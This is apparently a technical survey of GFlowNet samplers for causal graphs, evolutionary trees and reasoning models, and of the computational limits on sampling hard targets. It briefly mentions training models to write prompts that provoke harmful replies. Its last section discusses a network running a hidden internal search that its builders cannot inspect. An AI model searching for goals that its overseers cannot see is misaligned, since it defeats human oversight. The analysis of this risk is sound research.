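A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet that starts with no arrows and adds one at a time. A filter rules out any arrow that would close a loop. Every partial graph is a valid hypothesis, so the network can stop after any step.

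The reward is the graph's prior times its likelihood. The log reward is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. Adding an arrow changes only one term, so computing the detailed balance loss takes little compute.

Deleu and colleagues listed all 29,281 possible graphs on five variables to compute exact posteriors for 20 random problems with 100 observations each. The sampler's estimates of the probability of each arrow, and of each directed path between two variables, correlated strongly with the exact values. However, a sampler can get every arrow's probability right and still get the distribution over graphs wrong. Suppose half of the posterior lies on a graph with two particular arrows and half on a graph with neither. A sampler that includes each arrow independently with probability one half gets both arrow probabilities right,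 but half of its graphs contain exactly one of the two. Whitammer and colleagues later compared whole distributions, which would detect this kind of error. With exploratory training paths, their error on five-variable graphs was below 0.001, so GFlowNets do cover a known posterior at this size.

Deleu and colleagues also ran problems with 20 and 50 variables, which have too many possible graphs to list. They measured how close the samples came to the graph that had generated the data. The GFlowNet was competitive with two MCMC samplers at both sizes, though its results varied more at 50 variables, partly because the network underfitted. Closeness to the true graph doesn't test coverage of the posterior, because with only 100 observations a correct posterior may put most of its probability on other graphs.

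The same problem affects the test on real data, 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells. The reference graph, which biologists had inferred earlier, has 17 arrows. The GFlowNet's samples needed 22.9 changes on average to match it, and those of the two MCMC methods needed 22.7 and 21.8. BCD Nets had the best average, 18.1, but its 1,000 samples contained only two distinct graphs. An empty graph would need only 17 changes, fewer than the average for any of these methods.

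Equivalent graphs, which imply exactly the same statistical independences, provide a better test. These data cannot distinguish them, so a correct sampler has to produce them equally often. The GFlowNet sampled several groups of equivalent graphs and several graphs within a group, much as MCMC did. But one MCMC sampler found a group with a higher score than any the GFlowNet found.

Other researchers had already calculated the exact probability of each arrow for a larger set of 5,400 protein measurements, some taken after a chemical had disturbed the cells. The exact posterior had an area under the ROC curve of 0.816 against the reference graph, compared with 0.700 for the GFlowNet and 0.665 for MCMC. If all three used the same prior and likelihood, both samplers were far from the exact posterior, since a sampler that matched it would also have scored 0.816.

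Deleu and colleagues found that training gets harder as the dataset grows, because the posterior becomes very peaked. Suppose an arrow improves the fit by 0.1 log units per observation. Adding it multiplies the reward by about 22,000 with 100 observations, and by a number with 235 digits with 5,400 observations. The network's probabilities have to follow changes of that size. Rescaling the log-rewards would make training easier, but it would also flatten the target. The growing difficulty with larger datasets is worrying because well-tested scientific theories have a lot of data behind them.

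Later work widened the range of hypotheses. The original method needs a formula for the probability of the data under a graph, averaged over the unknown strengths of its links, and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) still presents it with that restriction. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) adds an approximate posterior over the links' strengths, and *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) uses a single GFlowNet to sample the graph and then its parameters. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) points out that dropping the filter on loops would extend the method to systems with feedback. It is still unclear whether the samplers cover large posteriors. Malek and colleagues reported near-chance scores for 13 variables in 2025, which is not encouraging, although a correct posterior might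 score badly there too.

Some network designs also cannot represent certain posteriors over graphs. Common graph networks describe a node by its surroundings, so they cannot distinguish two nodes with identical surroundings. da Silva and colleagues give an example in which a new edge can connect a node to either of two such nodes, and each choice leads to a different finished graph. The network must give both choices equal probability, whatever the graphs' rewards. Adding the time each node last changed to the network's input removes the problem. Deleu's network gives each variable its own label, which should protect it from this failure.

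### Evolutionary trees

An evolutionary tree has present-day species at its tips and their common ancestors at its forks. In *PhyloGFN*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) trained GFlowNets on eight standard sets of genetic sequences, each covering 27 to 64 species. There are about 6 × 10^31 possible tree shapes for 27 species and about 10^103 for 64.

The sampler starts with each species as a separate one-tip tree. At each step, it joins two trees under a new common ancestor and chooses the lengths of the two new branches, which represent the amount of genetic change. With 27 species, there are 351 pairs to choose from at the first step, and the tree is complete after 26 steps. All tree shapes have equal prior probability, so the reward is the probability of the observed sequences given the tree, times a prior on the branch lengths.

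These posteriors are a natural test for GFlowNets because they can have several separated modes on larger datasets, and Zhou and colleagues cite sampling from such modes as a known weakness of MCMC. A Markov chain usually rearranges one part of a tree at a time, and getting from one good tree to another may take several rearrangements, with a worse fit until the last one is made. Zhou's team combined most of the simpler exploration methods. They made half of the training steps random at first, kept the best trees in a replay buffer, and started with a flattened target that they sharpened in stages. Training took three to eight days per dataset.

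There are too many trees (10^31) to list, so Zhou and colleagues mainly checked their sampler by comparing its lower bound on the log-probability of the data, which corresponds to log Z, with an estimate from MrBayes, the standard MCMC program. Their first version rounded branch lengths to fixed values, and its bound was 27 units below the MrBayes estimate on the 59-species dataset. A later version with continuous lengths came within 0.9 units of MrBayes on all eight datasets.

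Missing half of the posterior would lower the bound by only 0.69. On the 27-species dataset, the bound and the MrBayes estimate differ by 0.02, and the estimate has an uncertainty of 0.18, so a drop of 0.69 would be noticeable unless MrBayes had missed the same half. On the 59-species dataset the uncertainty is 2.42, so the same drop could easily go unnoticed. The check is therefore weakest on some of the larger datasets, where separated modes are most likely.

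Zhou and colleagues also took trees from a rival method, VBPI-GNN, and compared the trees' true log-probabilities with those each sampler assigned. VBPI-GNN can only assemble trees from a set prepared in advance, so they added random choices to reach less probable trees.

| Trees tested | Correlation, GFlowNet | Correlation, VBPI-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | 0.62 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
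| 30% random choices | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| 50% random choices | 0.76 to 0.97 | 0.46 to 0.77 |

The GFlowNet was much better on improbable trees, but VBPI-GNN did better on the most probable ones in four of the eight datasets. The GFlowNet's correlation of 0.62 was on the 59-species dataset, using the version with rounded branch lengths. Because the test trees were not generated by the GFlowNet, this check could reveal a missing mode, but correlation is not very sensitive to one. If the GFlowNet gave every tree in a mode a thousandth of its correct probability, their log-probabilities would fall by 6.9. This would hardly change the correlation if the log-probabilities of the test trees span hundreds of units.

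A simpler version of the task, where the reward depends only on how few genetic changes a tree requires and the best trees tie exactly, gives more direct evidence. The GFlowNet found the same set of optimal trees as PAUP*, a leading search program, on every dataset. These sets ranged from one tree for the smallest dataset to 21 for the largest. The GFlowNet also learned similar probabilities for equally good trees, as a correct sampler should.

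Two later projects measured the distance to the exact posterior over tree shapes. *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets* (2024) splits 2,500 positions in the genetic sequences among five computers, trains a GFlowNet on each part and combines the results. The absolute errors in the combined distribution add up to 0.088, which makes the total variation distance 0.044. The sampler therefore can't have missed any mode that holds more than 4.4% of the probability. *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets* (2024) updates a trained sampler as new sequences arrive, which takes less than half as long as training from scratch and ends at a similar distance from the target.

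### Explanations in words

Edward Hu and colleagues (2024) applied GFlowNets to text in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. Each sample is an explanation that connects a question to a known answer, and a language model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward is the probability that the model, before this training, gives to the question, the explanation and the answer as a single text.

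Suppose the observation to explain is that the grass is wet. If the original language model gives "it rained" a probability of 0.02, and gives wet grass a probability of 0.9 after rain, the reward for that explanation is their product, 0.018. If the corresponding probabilities for "the sprinkler was on" are 0.01 and 0.9, its reward is 0.009, and the trained model should sample rain twice as often as the sprinkler. The target distribution is a posterior, but its prior and likelihood both come from the language model, so a perfect sampler would reproduce the probabilities that model assigns to explanations, including the wrong ones.

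Hu's team tested one case with a known target, in which a model had to write random whole numbers up to 100. GFlowNet training brought the numbers close to an even spread, while PPO left them badly skewed. Real explanations have no known target to compare with, and the main tests measured whether the explanations led to correct answers.

### Reasoning models trained on a reward distribution

Since 2025, researchers have used the same losses to train models that reason through mathematics and programming problems. The object is now a complete solution y to a problem x, and a program checks the final answer. The target is

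$$P(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for the solution, r is its score and β sets how much the score counts. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, note that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same optimum if it includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In that case, only the route to the optimum differs.

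If correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0, this target increases the weight of every correct solution by the same factor, e^β, so it doesn't spread probability evenly across methods. A model that originally reached the right answer by algebra nine times as often as by geometry should keep that nine-to-one ratio, and a method it almost never used should stay rare.

Bartoldson and colleagues used off-policy training to save time. Several processors write solutions into a shared replay buffer while another trains on them, so none has to wait. On grade-school mathematics, a model with a billion parameters trained nearly 50 times faster than with VinePPO, the only other method of similar accuracy. Relying more on old data hurt performance on a summarising task, where the model won 82% of comparisons when training favoured recent outputs for half of the queries, but only 67% when it did so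 for 40%.

Diversity was measured on only one task, writing prompts that provoke harmful replies. For a small model, the average distance between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.49 as the number of processors grew from 4 to 64, so more exploration produced more varied prompts. But slower GFlowNet training without the parallel system reached 0.65. For a larger model, the parallel system produced slightly more varied prompts, with an average distance of 0.35 to 0.37 against 0.32.

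*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) targets diversity directly, using a trajectory balance loss and a small extra network that learns Z for each problem. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces that network with an average over the solutions sampled for the same problem and limits the effect of outliers. The table compares the two methods with PPO and GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each solution relative to others for the same problem. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

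| Method | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 32B | Judged diversity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 1.21 |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 1.15 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random noise for log Z | 36.2% | 44.7% | |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% | 3.93 |

The two distribution-matching methods score highest on both accuracy and diversity. But the scores that Liu and colleagues list for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL are almost identical to those in Zhu's paper, so they probably come from Zhu's runs. Those runs trained on eight solutions per problem, while GFlowRL used 16, which may explain some of its lead. Limiting outliers also raised accuracy, which was 37.0% without it.

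### Does more diversity mean better coverage?

Another language model assigned the diversity scores by comparing 16 solutions to each problem. In Liu's version, a score of 1 means at least 14 solutions take essentially the same approach, and a score of 5 means no approach appears more than three times. A perfect sampler for the nine-to-one problem would use algebra in about 14 of 16 correct solutions and score close to 1. A high score could therefore mean that a sampler has moved away from its target.

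Varied solutions may also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured diversity on two sets of competition problems, and even their larger model got less than a quarter of its answers right on either set, so most of the variety the judge saw must have been among failed attempts. Results on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench are more useful here because they include the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. FlowRL beat GRPO by 4.0 percentage points on that measure and by 4.7 points on average accuracy. If the gain came mainly from trying a wider range of approaches, one would expect a larger gap in the share of problems solved at least once than in average accuracy.

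Replacing FlowRL's learned Z with random noise didn't lower the 7B model's accuracy and lowered the 32B model's by 3.7 points, which suggests that the learned value isn't very important. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra network that learns Z does so too slowly to help. Another likely reason is that FlowRL trains nearly on-policy, where errors in log Z largely cancel out of the average update. FlowRL reweights slightly outdated solutions to match the current policy, and without this step the 7B model's accuracy fell to 26.7%. Like other nearly on-policy training, FlowRL does little to make the model recover a mode it has lost.

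Liu and colleagues ran one test with a known target, a mixture of three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 training steps, about as many as a reasoning model usually gets, GRPO had collapsed onto one peak. FlowRL's samples were nearly uniform, missing the peaks' structure with or without a learned Z. GFlowRL spread its samples over several peaks more successfully. This supports GFlowRL, the newer method, but the task contains no text, and three peaks are far fewer than the number of ways to solve a hard problem.

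Both methods also change the target by dividing a solution's log-probability by its length, because long solutions otherwise make training unstable. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for what a sampler with zero loss would then produce, and it favours longer correct solutions. Suppose the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, half of those times in 1,000 tokens and half in 2,000. The intended target gives the two lengths equal shares, but under the formula with GFlowRL's β of 8, the short solutions get 7% and the long ones 93%. Liu and colleagues consider the effect mild because solutions to the same problem tend to be similar in length, but even with 1,000 and 1,100 tokens the split would be 39% to 61%.

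### How much of the 2025 caveat still holds?

In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues cautioned that these methods had worked only on theories that came from a single domain and were short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models. The limit on network size no longer holds for text, since Liu and colleagues have trained a model with 235 billion parameters on solutions of up to 32,000 tokens. Its average accuracy in mathematics rose from 81.3% to 83.4%, while GRPO reached 82.4% with more than three times as many training steps. FlowRL failed to converge when used to train the same model.

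But the reward for those solutions depends on whether an answer is correct, not on how well a theory explains a body of data. The problems that do involve hypotheses explaining data are still small, and exact checks have been done on even smaller ones.

| Hypothesis | Largest problem in these studies | Largest exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | 50 variables | 5 variables for whole graphs, 11 for single arrows |
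| Evolutionary tree | 64 species | Tree shapes few enough to list |
| Reasoning text | 32,000 tokens | None |

The samplers in these experiments also still worked within one domain at a time. Each causal graph described one fixed list of variables, each tree covered one group of species, and the reasoning models trained on mathematics and programming separately. The toxic theory in the reservoir example has to connect a chemical reaction to its effect on the human body. The Explainer in the 2026 design would therefore have to propose statements about both, which none of these experiments required of a sampler.

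## What must each step compute when the target is hard?

Even with ideal training paths, a sampler may miss modes because the correct probabilities take too much computation to work out.

If each object has only one construction path, the flow through a partial object is the summed reward of its completions, and the forward policy is a ratio of flows:

$$F(s)=\sum_{x\ \text{completes}\ s}R(x),\qquad P_F(s'|s)=\frac{F(s')}{F(s)}.$$

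The network outputs only a few probabilities per step, but each one is a ratio of sums that may have billions of terms. The network can sometimes output the right probabilities without computing those sums. For example, the two branches at the first bit of the two-bit target are symmetric, so each should get probability 1/2. The probabilities become hard to compute when the branches differ in ways that matter only many steps later.

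### Counting satisfying assignments

Suppose an object is a string of four bits, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has a reward of 1 if it satisfies all three of these conditions, and 0 otherwise:

- x₁ or x₂ is true.
- x₁ is false or x₃ is true.
- x₂ is false, or x₃ is true, or x₄ is true.

Seven of the 16 strings qualify. The flow through a partial string is the number of ways to complete it into a qualifying string, so each step of an exact sampler compares two counts.

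| Bits so far | Solutions if the next bit is 0 | Solutions if the next bit is 1 | Correct probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | 4/7 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 10 or 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011, 101 or 111 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

When a sampler sets four binary variables one at a time, its first choice depends on all 16 possible strings, while its last requires testing only two finished strings. With n variables, the first choice compares how many strings pass the test in each of two sets of 2^(n−1).

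A sampler could skip the counting and choose evenly between any values that don't yet break a condition. On this formula it would find all seven solutions, but it would produce 0101 a quarter of the time instead of a seventh. On larger formulas it would also reach partial assignments that can't be completed into a solution. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that must meet a requirement on the whole text, such as a rhyme or a fixed ending. Even if each next-word probability is quick to compute, correcting all of them exactly for such a requirement is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula, for which no fast algorithm is known.

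An exact sampler would also be a counting algorithm. It produces 0101 with probability 3/7 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/7, so multiplying the step probabilities shows that there are seven solutions. Even an approximate sampler that returned a solution only 1% of the time, whenever one existed, would solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a search problem with no known fast algorithm.

A sum with many terms can still be easy to compute. Suppose the only condition on a 40-bit string is that no two 1s are adjacent. About 268 million strings qualify, but the number of valid completions depends only on the last bit and the number of bits left. Each count is the sum of the two before it, so about 40 additions give the correct probability that the first bit is 0, which is 0.618. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* identifies this as the tractable case, where each element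 depends only on its neighbour.

### Flow as a value function

Reinforcement learning has its own name for a number that summarises everything that could follow from a position, which is a value function. Tiapkin and Naumov (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, gave the general form of the link between the two fields. In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, an agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable as well as its ordinary reward. Let the agent receive log R(x) when it finishes an object, and a bonus of −log π for each step it takes with probability π. The best average total it can get from s onwards is

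$$V(s)=\max_\pi\sum_{s'}\pi(s'|s)\left[V(s')-\log\pi(s'|s)\right]=\log\sum_{s'}e^{V(s')}.$$

The agent reaches the maximum by choosing s' with probability $e^{V(s')-V(s)}$. At a finished object, $e^{V(x)}=R(x)$. One step earlier, $e^{V(s)}$ is the sum of the rewards reachable in one step. Repeating this backward shows that, for any state s, it is the sum of the rewards of all completions of s. So V(s) = log F(s), and the value of the empty object is log Z. In the four-bit example, the starting value is log 7, or 1.95, and the value after writing 1 is log 4, or 1.39. The best probability of writing 1 is therefore e^(1.39−1.95), or 4/7, as in the table.

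An accurate policy thus encodes the result of looking ahead to every possible ending. The network may compute this result without examining each ending, by using an answer stored during training or a shortcut like the 40 additions.

The value here also differs from the one a chess program uses, because it is the total reward of all the objects a branch leads to, rather than the value of the best continuation. If one branch leads to a single object with a reward of a million and another leads to a billion objects with a reward of 1 each, the sampler should take the second branch a thousand times as often, even though the first contains the best object.

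When an object can be built in several ways, this agent counts its reward once for each route. Adding log P_B(s|s') to the reward for each step, as Ent-PPO does, corrects this and gives

$$F(s)=\sum_{s'}P_B(s|s')\,F(s'),$$

and F(s) becomes a weighted sum over completions, where each weight is the share of an object's reward that the backward policy routes through s. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, proved that the correction works with any choice of backward policy. It fixes the double counting but leaves the sum as long as before.

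### Phase transitions along the sampling path

Results about Boolean formulas concern the hardest instances, and practical ones are often much easier. Physicists have studied typical instances of random problems through spin glasses, models of many spins with random interactions that cannot all be satisfied at once. A configuration with energy E has reward e^(−E/T), so lowering the temperature T makes the target more rugged.

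*Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (Ghio, Dandi and colleagues, 2023) examines which of these targets a step-by-step sampler could handle if its network were as good as any efficient algorithm. An autoregressive sampler sets one variable at a time, as a GFlowNet does when it writes a string from left to right. Partway through, it has to infer the remaining variables from those already set. Diffusion and flow samplers start from random noise and remove it gradually, so they have to infer the finished configuration from a noisy version of it.

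In some models, the correct inference changes abruptly as more spins are set. A few set spins give little information about the rest. Past a certain fraction, the set spins almost determine the rest, but for a range just past that point, the best known algorithms still return the uninformative answer, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Physicists call the abrupt change a first-order phase transition. Ghio and colleagues argue that a sampler whose path crosses this range will fail, because no known efficient algorithm gives the correct probabilities there.

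A Markov chain needs only the change in energy from a small move, so it never has to make that inference. The next table gives the lowest temperature at which each kind of sampler should work on two standard models in which spins interact in groups of three. Langevin dynamics is a continuous method, related to MCMC, that follows the slope of the log reward with added noise.

| Model | MCMC or Langevin | Diffusion or flow | Autoregressive |
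|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous spins (spherical) | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| Up-or-down spins (Ising) | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.759 |

At a temperature of 0.69, a plain Markov chain should sample the continuous model efficiently, while a sampler that sets one spin at a time fails. Below 0.612, physicists expect every efficient method to fail.

The order reverses when the task is to recover a hidden signal from noisy data. Ghio and colleagues studied a vector of mostly zeros, observed through noisy products of pairs of its entries. Once the noise is low enough for the best known inference algorithm to work, all the step-by-step samplers should work too. MCMC and Langevin dynamics probably need even less noise, because they get stuck in poor configurations that the other samplers avoid by working with probabilities. This result is more encouraging for a Scientist AI, because a posterior over hypotheses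 is also a distribution over hidden causes given data.

Both results rest on calculations for very large systems and on conjectures about what efficient algorithms can do. Ghio and colleagues don't expect the exponentially hard stretch in models where each spin interacts only with nearby spins in ordinary space. They didn't train GFlowNets, but a GFlowNet that sets spins one at a time in random order needs the same conditional probabilities, whichever loss it uses.

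### Experiments on hard instances

The first experiments looked promising. In *Boosting Monte Carlo simulations of spin glasses using autoregressive neural networks*, McNaughton, Milošević and colleagues (2020) trained a network on samples from a two-dimensional spin glass and used it to propose whole configurations to a Markov chain. The chain corrects for the network's errors by accepting or rejecting each proposal. They started training at a high temperature, where samples are easy to get, then lowered the temperature in stages. The method kept working at temperatures where ordinary chains were impractically slow.

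Two-dimensional spin glasses are fairly easy, though, because a fast algorithm can find their lowest-energy state. *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* (Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the success on a 10 by 10 lattice, where the network made sampling about 100 times faster at one moderately low temperature. The paper then tests colouring on random graphs with 250 nodes, ten colours and an average of 40 neighbours per node. The reward falls with each link that joins two nodes of the same colour.

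Networks trained on true samples, up to 100,000 of them, proposed colourings with too many clashes, and the chain's acceptance rate fell exponentially as the temperature dropped. This training already failed at a temperature of 0.5, far above the 0.177 below which local chains become exponentially slow. Networks trained on their own samples with the reverse divergence, which on-policy trajectory balance also follows, had good acceptance rates but collapsed, so the chain kept accepting proposals from the same small part of the target.

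Better exploration could not have helped the networks trained on true samples, because those samples already covered the target in the right proportions. Larger networks overfitted, and setting the most connected nodes first made no qualitative difference. Ciarella and colleagues leave open whether a larger network with far more data would do better.

Later work suggests that the type of ruggedness matters a great deal. In *Dynamical Criticality of a Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo algorithm*, Miyamoto, Ohzeki and Nishikawa (2026) used a random graph where each spin has three neighbours and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins differ. This model also becomes a spin glass at low temperatures, but the transition is continuous rather than abrupt. With enough training data, the network sped up sampling more than a hundredfold. Doubling the number of spins multiplied the time between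 independent samples by about 1.7, compared with 2 for the local chain.

But the number of true samples needed for training grew by a factor of about 2.8 with each doubling of system size. So on a large enough system, producing the training data takes longer than running the local chain, and a GFlowNet that has to find its own samples would do even worse. With 2,048 training samples on graphs of 128 nodes, the chain accepted fewer than one proposal in 10,000 on about 5% of the graphs, and these graphs accounted for most of the overall slowdown. Miyamoto and colleagues found no clear link between these failures and a standard measure of how separated the modes are.

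Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025), in *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization*, alternated a neural network's proposals with ordinary single-spin moves on three-dimensional spin glasses. On systems of 1,000 spins, their method found the lowest-energy configuration faster than simulated annealing, a standard search that gradually cools a Markov chain. On 2,744 spins, it also consistently beat population annealing, which cools many copies together and keeps the better ones. Without the single-spin moves, it almost always failed on the harder instance they examined.

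Their task is optimization, however, so a search succeeds as soon as it finds one best configuration, even if it misses every other mode. Ciarella's failures and Del Bono's success are compatible because they concern different models and different goals.

### An easy target with a hard path

In the spin-glass models, the target itself becomes hard to sample at low temperatures. But Montanari and Vu (2025), in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, found targets that are easy to sample directly and that diffusion still gets wrong. Their main example is a random n by n matrix, formed by multiplying a column vector of length n by its transpose. The vector has +1/√k or −1/√k in k randomly chosen positions and zeros elsewhere.

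A diffusion sampler instead has to estimate the matrix from a noisy version of it. For large n and suitable k, the noisy matrix is enough to identify the true one once the signal strength passes 2k log(n/k), but the known fast algorithms need a strength of n/2. With n = 350 and k = 20, these thresholds are about 114 and 175. Between these thresholds, an efficient denoiser can do no better than guess the average of all the matrices, which is close to zero.

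This makes sampling fail. Up to a strength of 175, nothing pushes the sampler towards any particular matrix. Beyond that point, a good denoiser detects that its input is pure noise and still returns zero. Montanari and Vu prove that, if the standard conjecture about fast algorithms holds, every nearly optimal efficient denoiser fails in this way as long as its output doesn't change too sharply with its input.

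An experiment with a trained graph neural network confirmed the prediction. The target was the zero matrix half of the time and a random sparse matrix otherwise. The network removed noise more accurately than the standard algorithm, yet almost everything it generated was close to zero. It had lost the half of the target made up of random sparse matrices, even though its training loss was about as low as any efficient network is expected to reach.

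Diffusion can sample the vector easily, so choosing the vector first and then computing the matrix from it removes the problem. A GFlowNet that wrote the matrix entry by entry could do something similar by writing the diagonal first, which would fix the k positions, and then one further row, which would fix the signs. Those entries would determine all the others. The barrier comes from the path diffusion takes to the target, so it needn't apply to a sampler that takes another path.

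### One pass for the first choice

A GFlowNet with T construction steps runs its network T times, so a 12-layer network that sets 40 Boolean variables runs 480 layers in sequence to produce each string. The first choice depends on the largest sum of rewards over possible completions, but it is computed with only 12 of those layers. Widening the network lets it do more computation in parallel but doesn't increase the number of sequential operations.

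| Choice | Partial strings the network may face | Completions of each | Layers for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 12 |
| 21st | about 1 million | about 1 million | 12 |
| 40th | 550 billion | 2 | 12 |

If the network samples from only one formula, the first choice is easy because the correct probability is a single number, which training can store in the weights. Miyamoto and colleagues' network works this way, since its probability for the first spin doesn't depend on any input. The last choice is also easy, because the network only has to test two strings. The middle choices are the hardest because there are too many partial strings to memorise and too many completions to check.

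Storage no longer helps when the network receives a new formula each time, so the network has to compute even the first probability within one pass. The Explainer in the 2026 Scientist AI design has the same problem, because it has to propose statements for whatever question arrives.

Small errors also compound along the path. If a network overestimates the probability by 10% at each of 40 steps towards some object, it produces that object about 45 times as often as it should.

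### Changing the order, the memory or the commitment

Changing the construction order can simplify most of the steps. In the four-bit formula, suppose the sampler sets x₃ first. Setting x₃ = 1 satisfies two of the three conditions and leaves only "x₁ or x₂". The later choices become trivial, but to make the first choice, the sampler still needs to know that six of the seven solutions have x₃ = 1 and one has x₃ = 0.

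No order avoids the counting entirely, because an exact sampler satisfies the trajectory balance equation on every path, and anyone who knows the reward and the backward probability can solve that equation for Z. Reordering can therefore produce an exact and efficient sampler only if Z is easy to compute. Z is easy to compute for Montanari and Vu's matrices, where a formula gives the number of vectors, but not for general Boolean formulas.

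For scientific hypotheses, reordering also runs into the wet-grass problem. Choosing a cause first and then simulating its effects is easy, but it samples from the prior rather than the posterior.

**Memory of the path.** A standard GFlowNet network receives the current partial object but not what it computed at earlier steps. In their work on path-dependent samplers, da Silva and colleagues illustrate the benefit of memory with a four-peaked target on a line, where the sampler either stops at its current position or moves on. A linear policy that received only its position missed the peaks, while a linear policy with a running total from earlier steps matched the target almost perfectly. A deeper network could have fitted these peaks without memory. On harder targets, though, memory would let the 21st choice build on the network's 20 earlier passes, although it would not help with the first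 choice.

Early steps can be somewhat less accurate if the sampler can revise its choices later. Del Bono and colleagues revise finished configurations, applying 15 rounds of single-spin moves after each proposal. Like other local searches, these moves repair details well but rarely reach another mode.

Of the options, letting the network write out intermediate reasoning before it sets any variables changes the first choice most. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the 12-layer network runs 12,000 layers before it sets the first variable. That is more than enough for the 40 additions in the adjacent-1s example, but far too little to check a trillion strings one by one.

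Written working also lets a network choose in the right proportions without calculating them. For example, it could simulate a Markov chain in its working and copy the final state as its answer. This should work on the continuous spin model at a temperature of 0.69, where setting the spins directly fails. But many workings can lead to the same answer, so the backward policy has to divide each object's reward among them, and learning that division may also be hard.

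Montanari and Vu give a related construction for diffusion, in which the sampler picks a finished object at random at the start and then moves directly toward it. The samples are correct, but the squared denoising error is about twice that of always predicting zero, so ordinary training would move the model away from this solution.

### When a fast algorithm exists but training misses it

Nobody knows a fast algorithm for counting the solutions of general formulas or for sampling the three-spin models at very low temperatures. More exploration, larger networks and longer reasoning may let a sampler handle larger problems, but there is no reason to expect them to remove the exponential growth in computation.

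Other targets do have fast sampling algorithms. Montanari and Vu mention random linear codes, in which each bit of a long string is the parity of a fixed, random selection of bits from a shorter one. An algorithm can sample a codeword by choosing the short string's bits with fair coin flips and computing the parities. A diffusion sampler would have to decode noisy codewords, and no fast method for that is known. A GFlowNet that generates the codeword from left to right has the earlier bits without noise, so it could use linear algebra to check whether they determine the next bit or leave it a fair coin flip. An efficient exact policy therefore exists, but the determined bits are parities of earlier bits, and gradient descent has great trouble learning parities.

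Training can fail on much simpler targets too. Ciarella and colleagues studied a magnet in which any two spins have lower energy when they align, so the target has one mode with most spins up and another with most spins down. A good policy sets the first spin at random and biases each later spin toward the majority so far. A single-layer network can represent this policy, and learned it from true samples. When the network trained on its own samples with the reverse divergence, it almost always ended in one of two collapsed solutions, and the chance of reaching the correct solution seemed to fall to zero as the number of spins grew.

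Comparing the two kinds of training helps show why a sampler fails. Training on true samples solved the problem on the magnet, so the network's size was not the cause there. It did not solve the problem on graph colouring, so the cause there was the network, the amount of data or the target itself.

True samples from hard targets are scarce, but Ciarella and colleagues describe a way to get one, called quiet planting, which picks a random colouring first and then builds a random graph around it. Above a certain temperature, the colouring is a fair sample from the target for that graph, even if no chain could have found it in a reasonable time. An experimenter could plant colourings in many graphs, train a sampler on each graph without revealing the colouring, and then compute the probability that the sampler gives to the planted colouring. If the samplers typically miss half of the target's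 probability, about half of the planted colourings should get almost no probability from their samplers.

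## Does training build a search process inside the network?

Search can happen in three places when a GFlowNet learns a hard target. An explicit procedure, such as local search, may look for high-reward objects and supply the paths that build them as training data. The sampler may also search across its construction steps, for example by writing out several explanations before choosing one. Finally, the network may search inside a single forward pass, generating, comparing and discarding candidates in its activations before it outputs the probabilities for one step. People can log the candidates that a training procedure tries and read the sampler's partial objects and written reasoning. A search inside a forward pass leaves no such record, so the builders of a Scientist AI that contained one might not know what it was searching for.

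### Why a hard target might reward internal search

Suppose a sampler receives a new graph each time and builds a path from a start node along one of two branches. One branch ends at a node with reward 9 and the other at a node with reward 1. The input lists the links in random order, so nothing near the start shows which branch is better. The correct policy takes the better branch with probability 0.9. A network that can't trace the branches can do no better than choose evenly. With the correct Z of 10, its average trajectory balance loss is then about 1.5. A network that traces them can bring the loss to zero.

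Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss, so it should lead the network to trace the branches if it can find a way. The same argument applies to harder targets, because log flow is a value function. If each formula or scientific question is new, the network can't rely on stored answers, and search may be one way to work out the flows.

### Cheaper ways to lower the loss

Most GFlowNet experiments train one network on one fixed target, so the weights can store much of the answer. On HyperGrid, a network doesn't need to search once it has learned that all the corners are alike. Stored answers would help the Explainer less because its questions keep changing.

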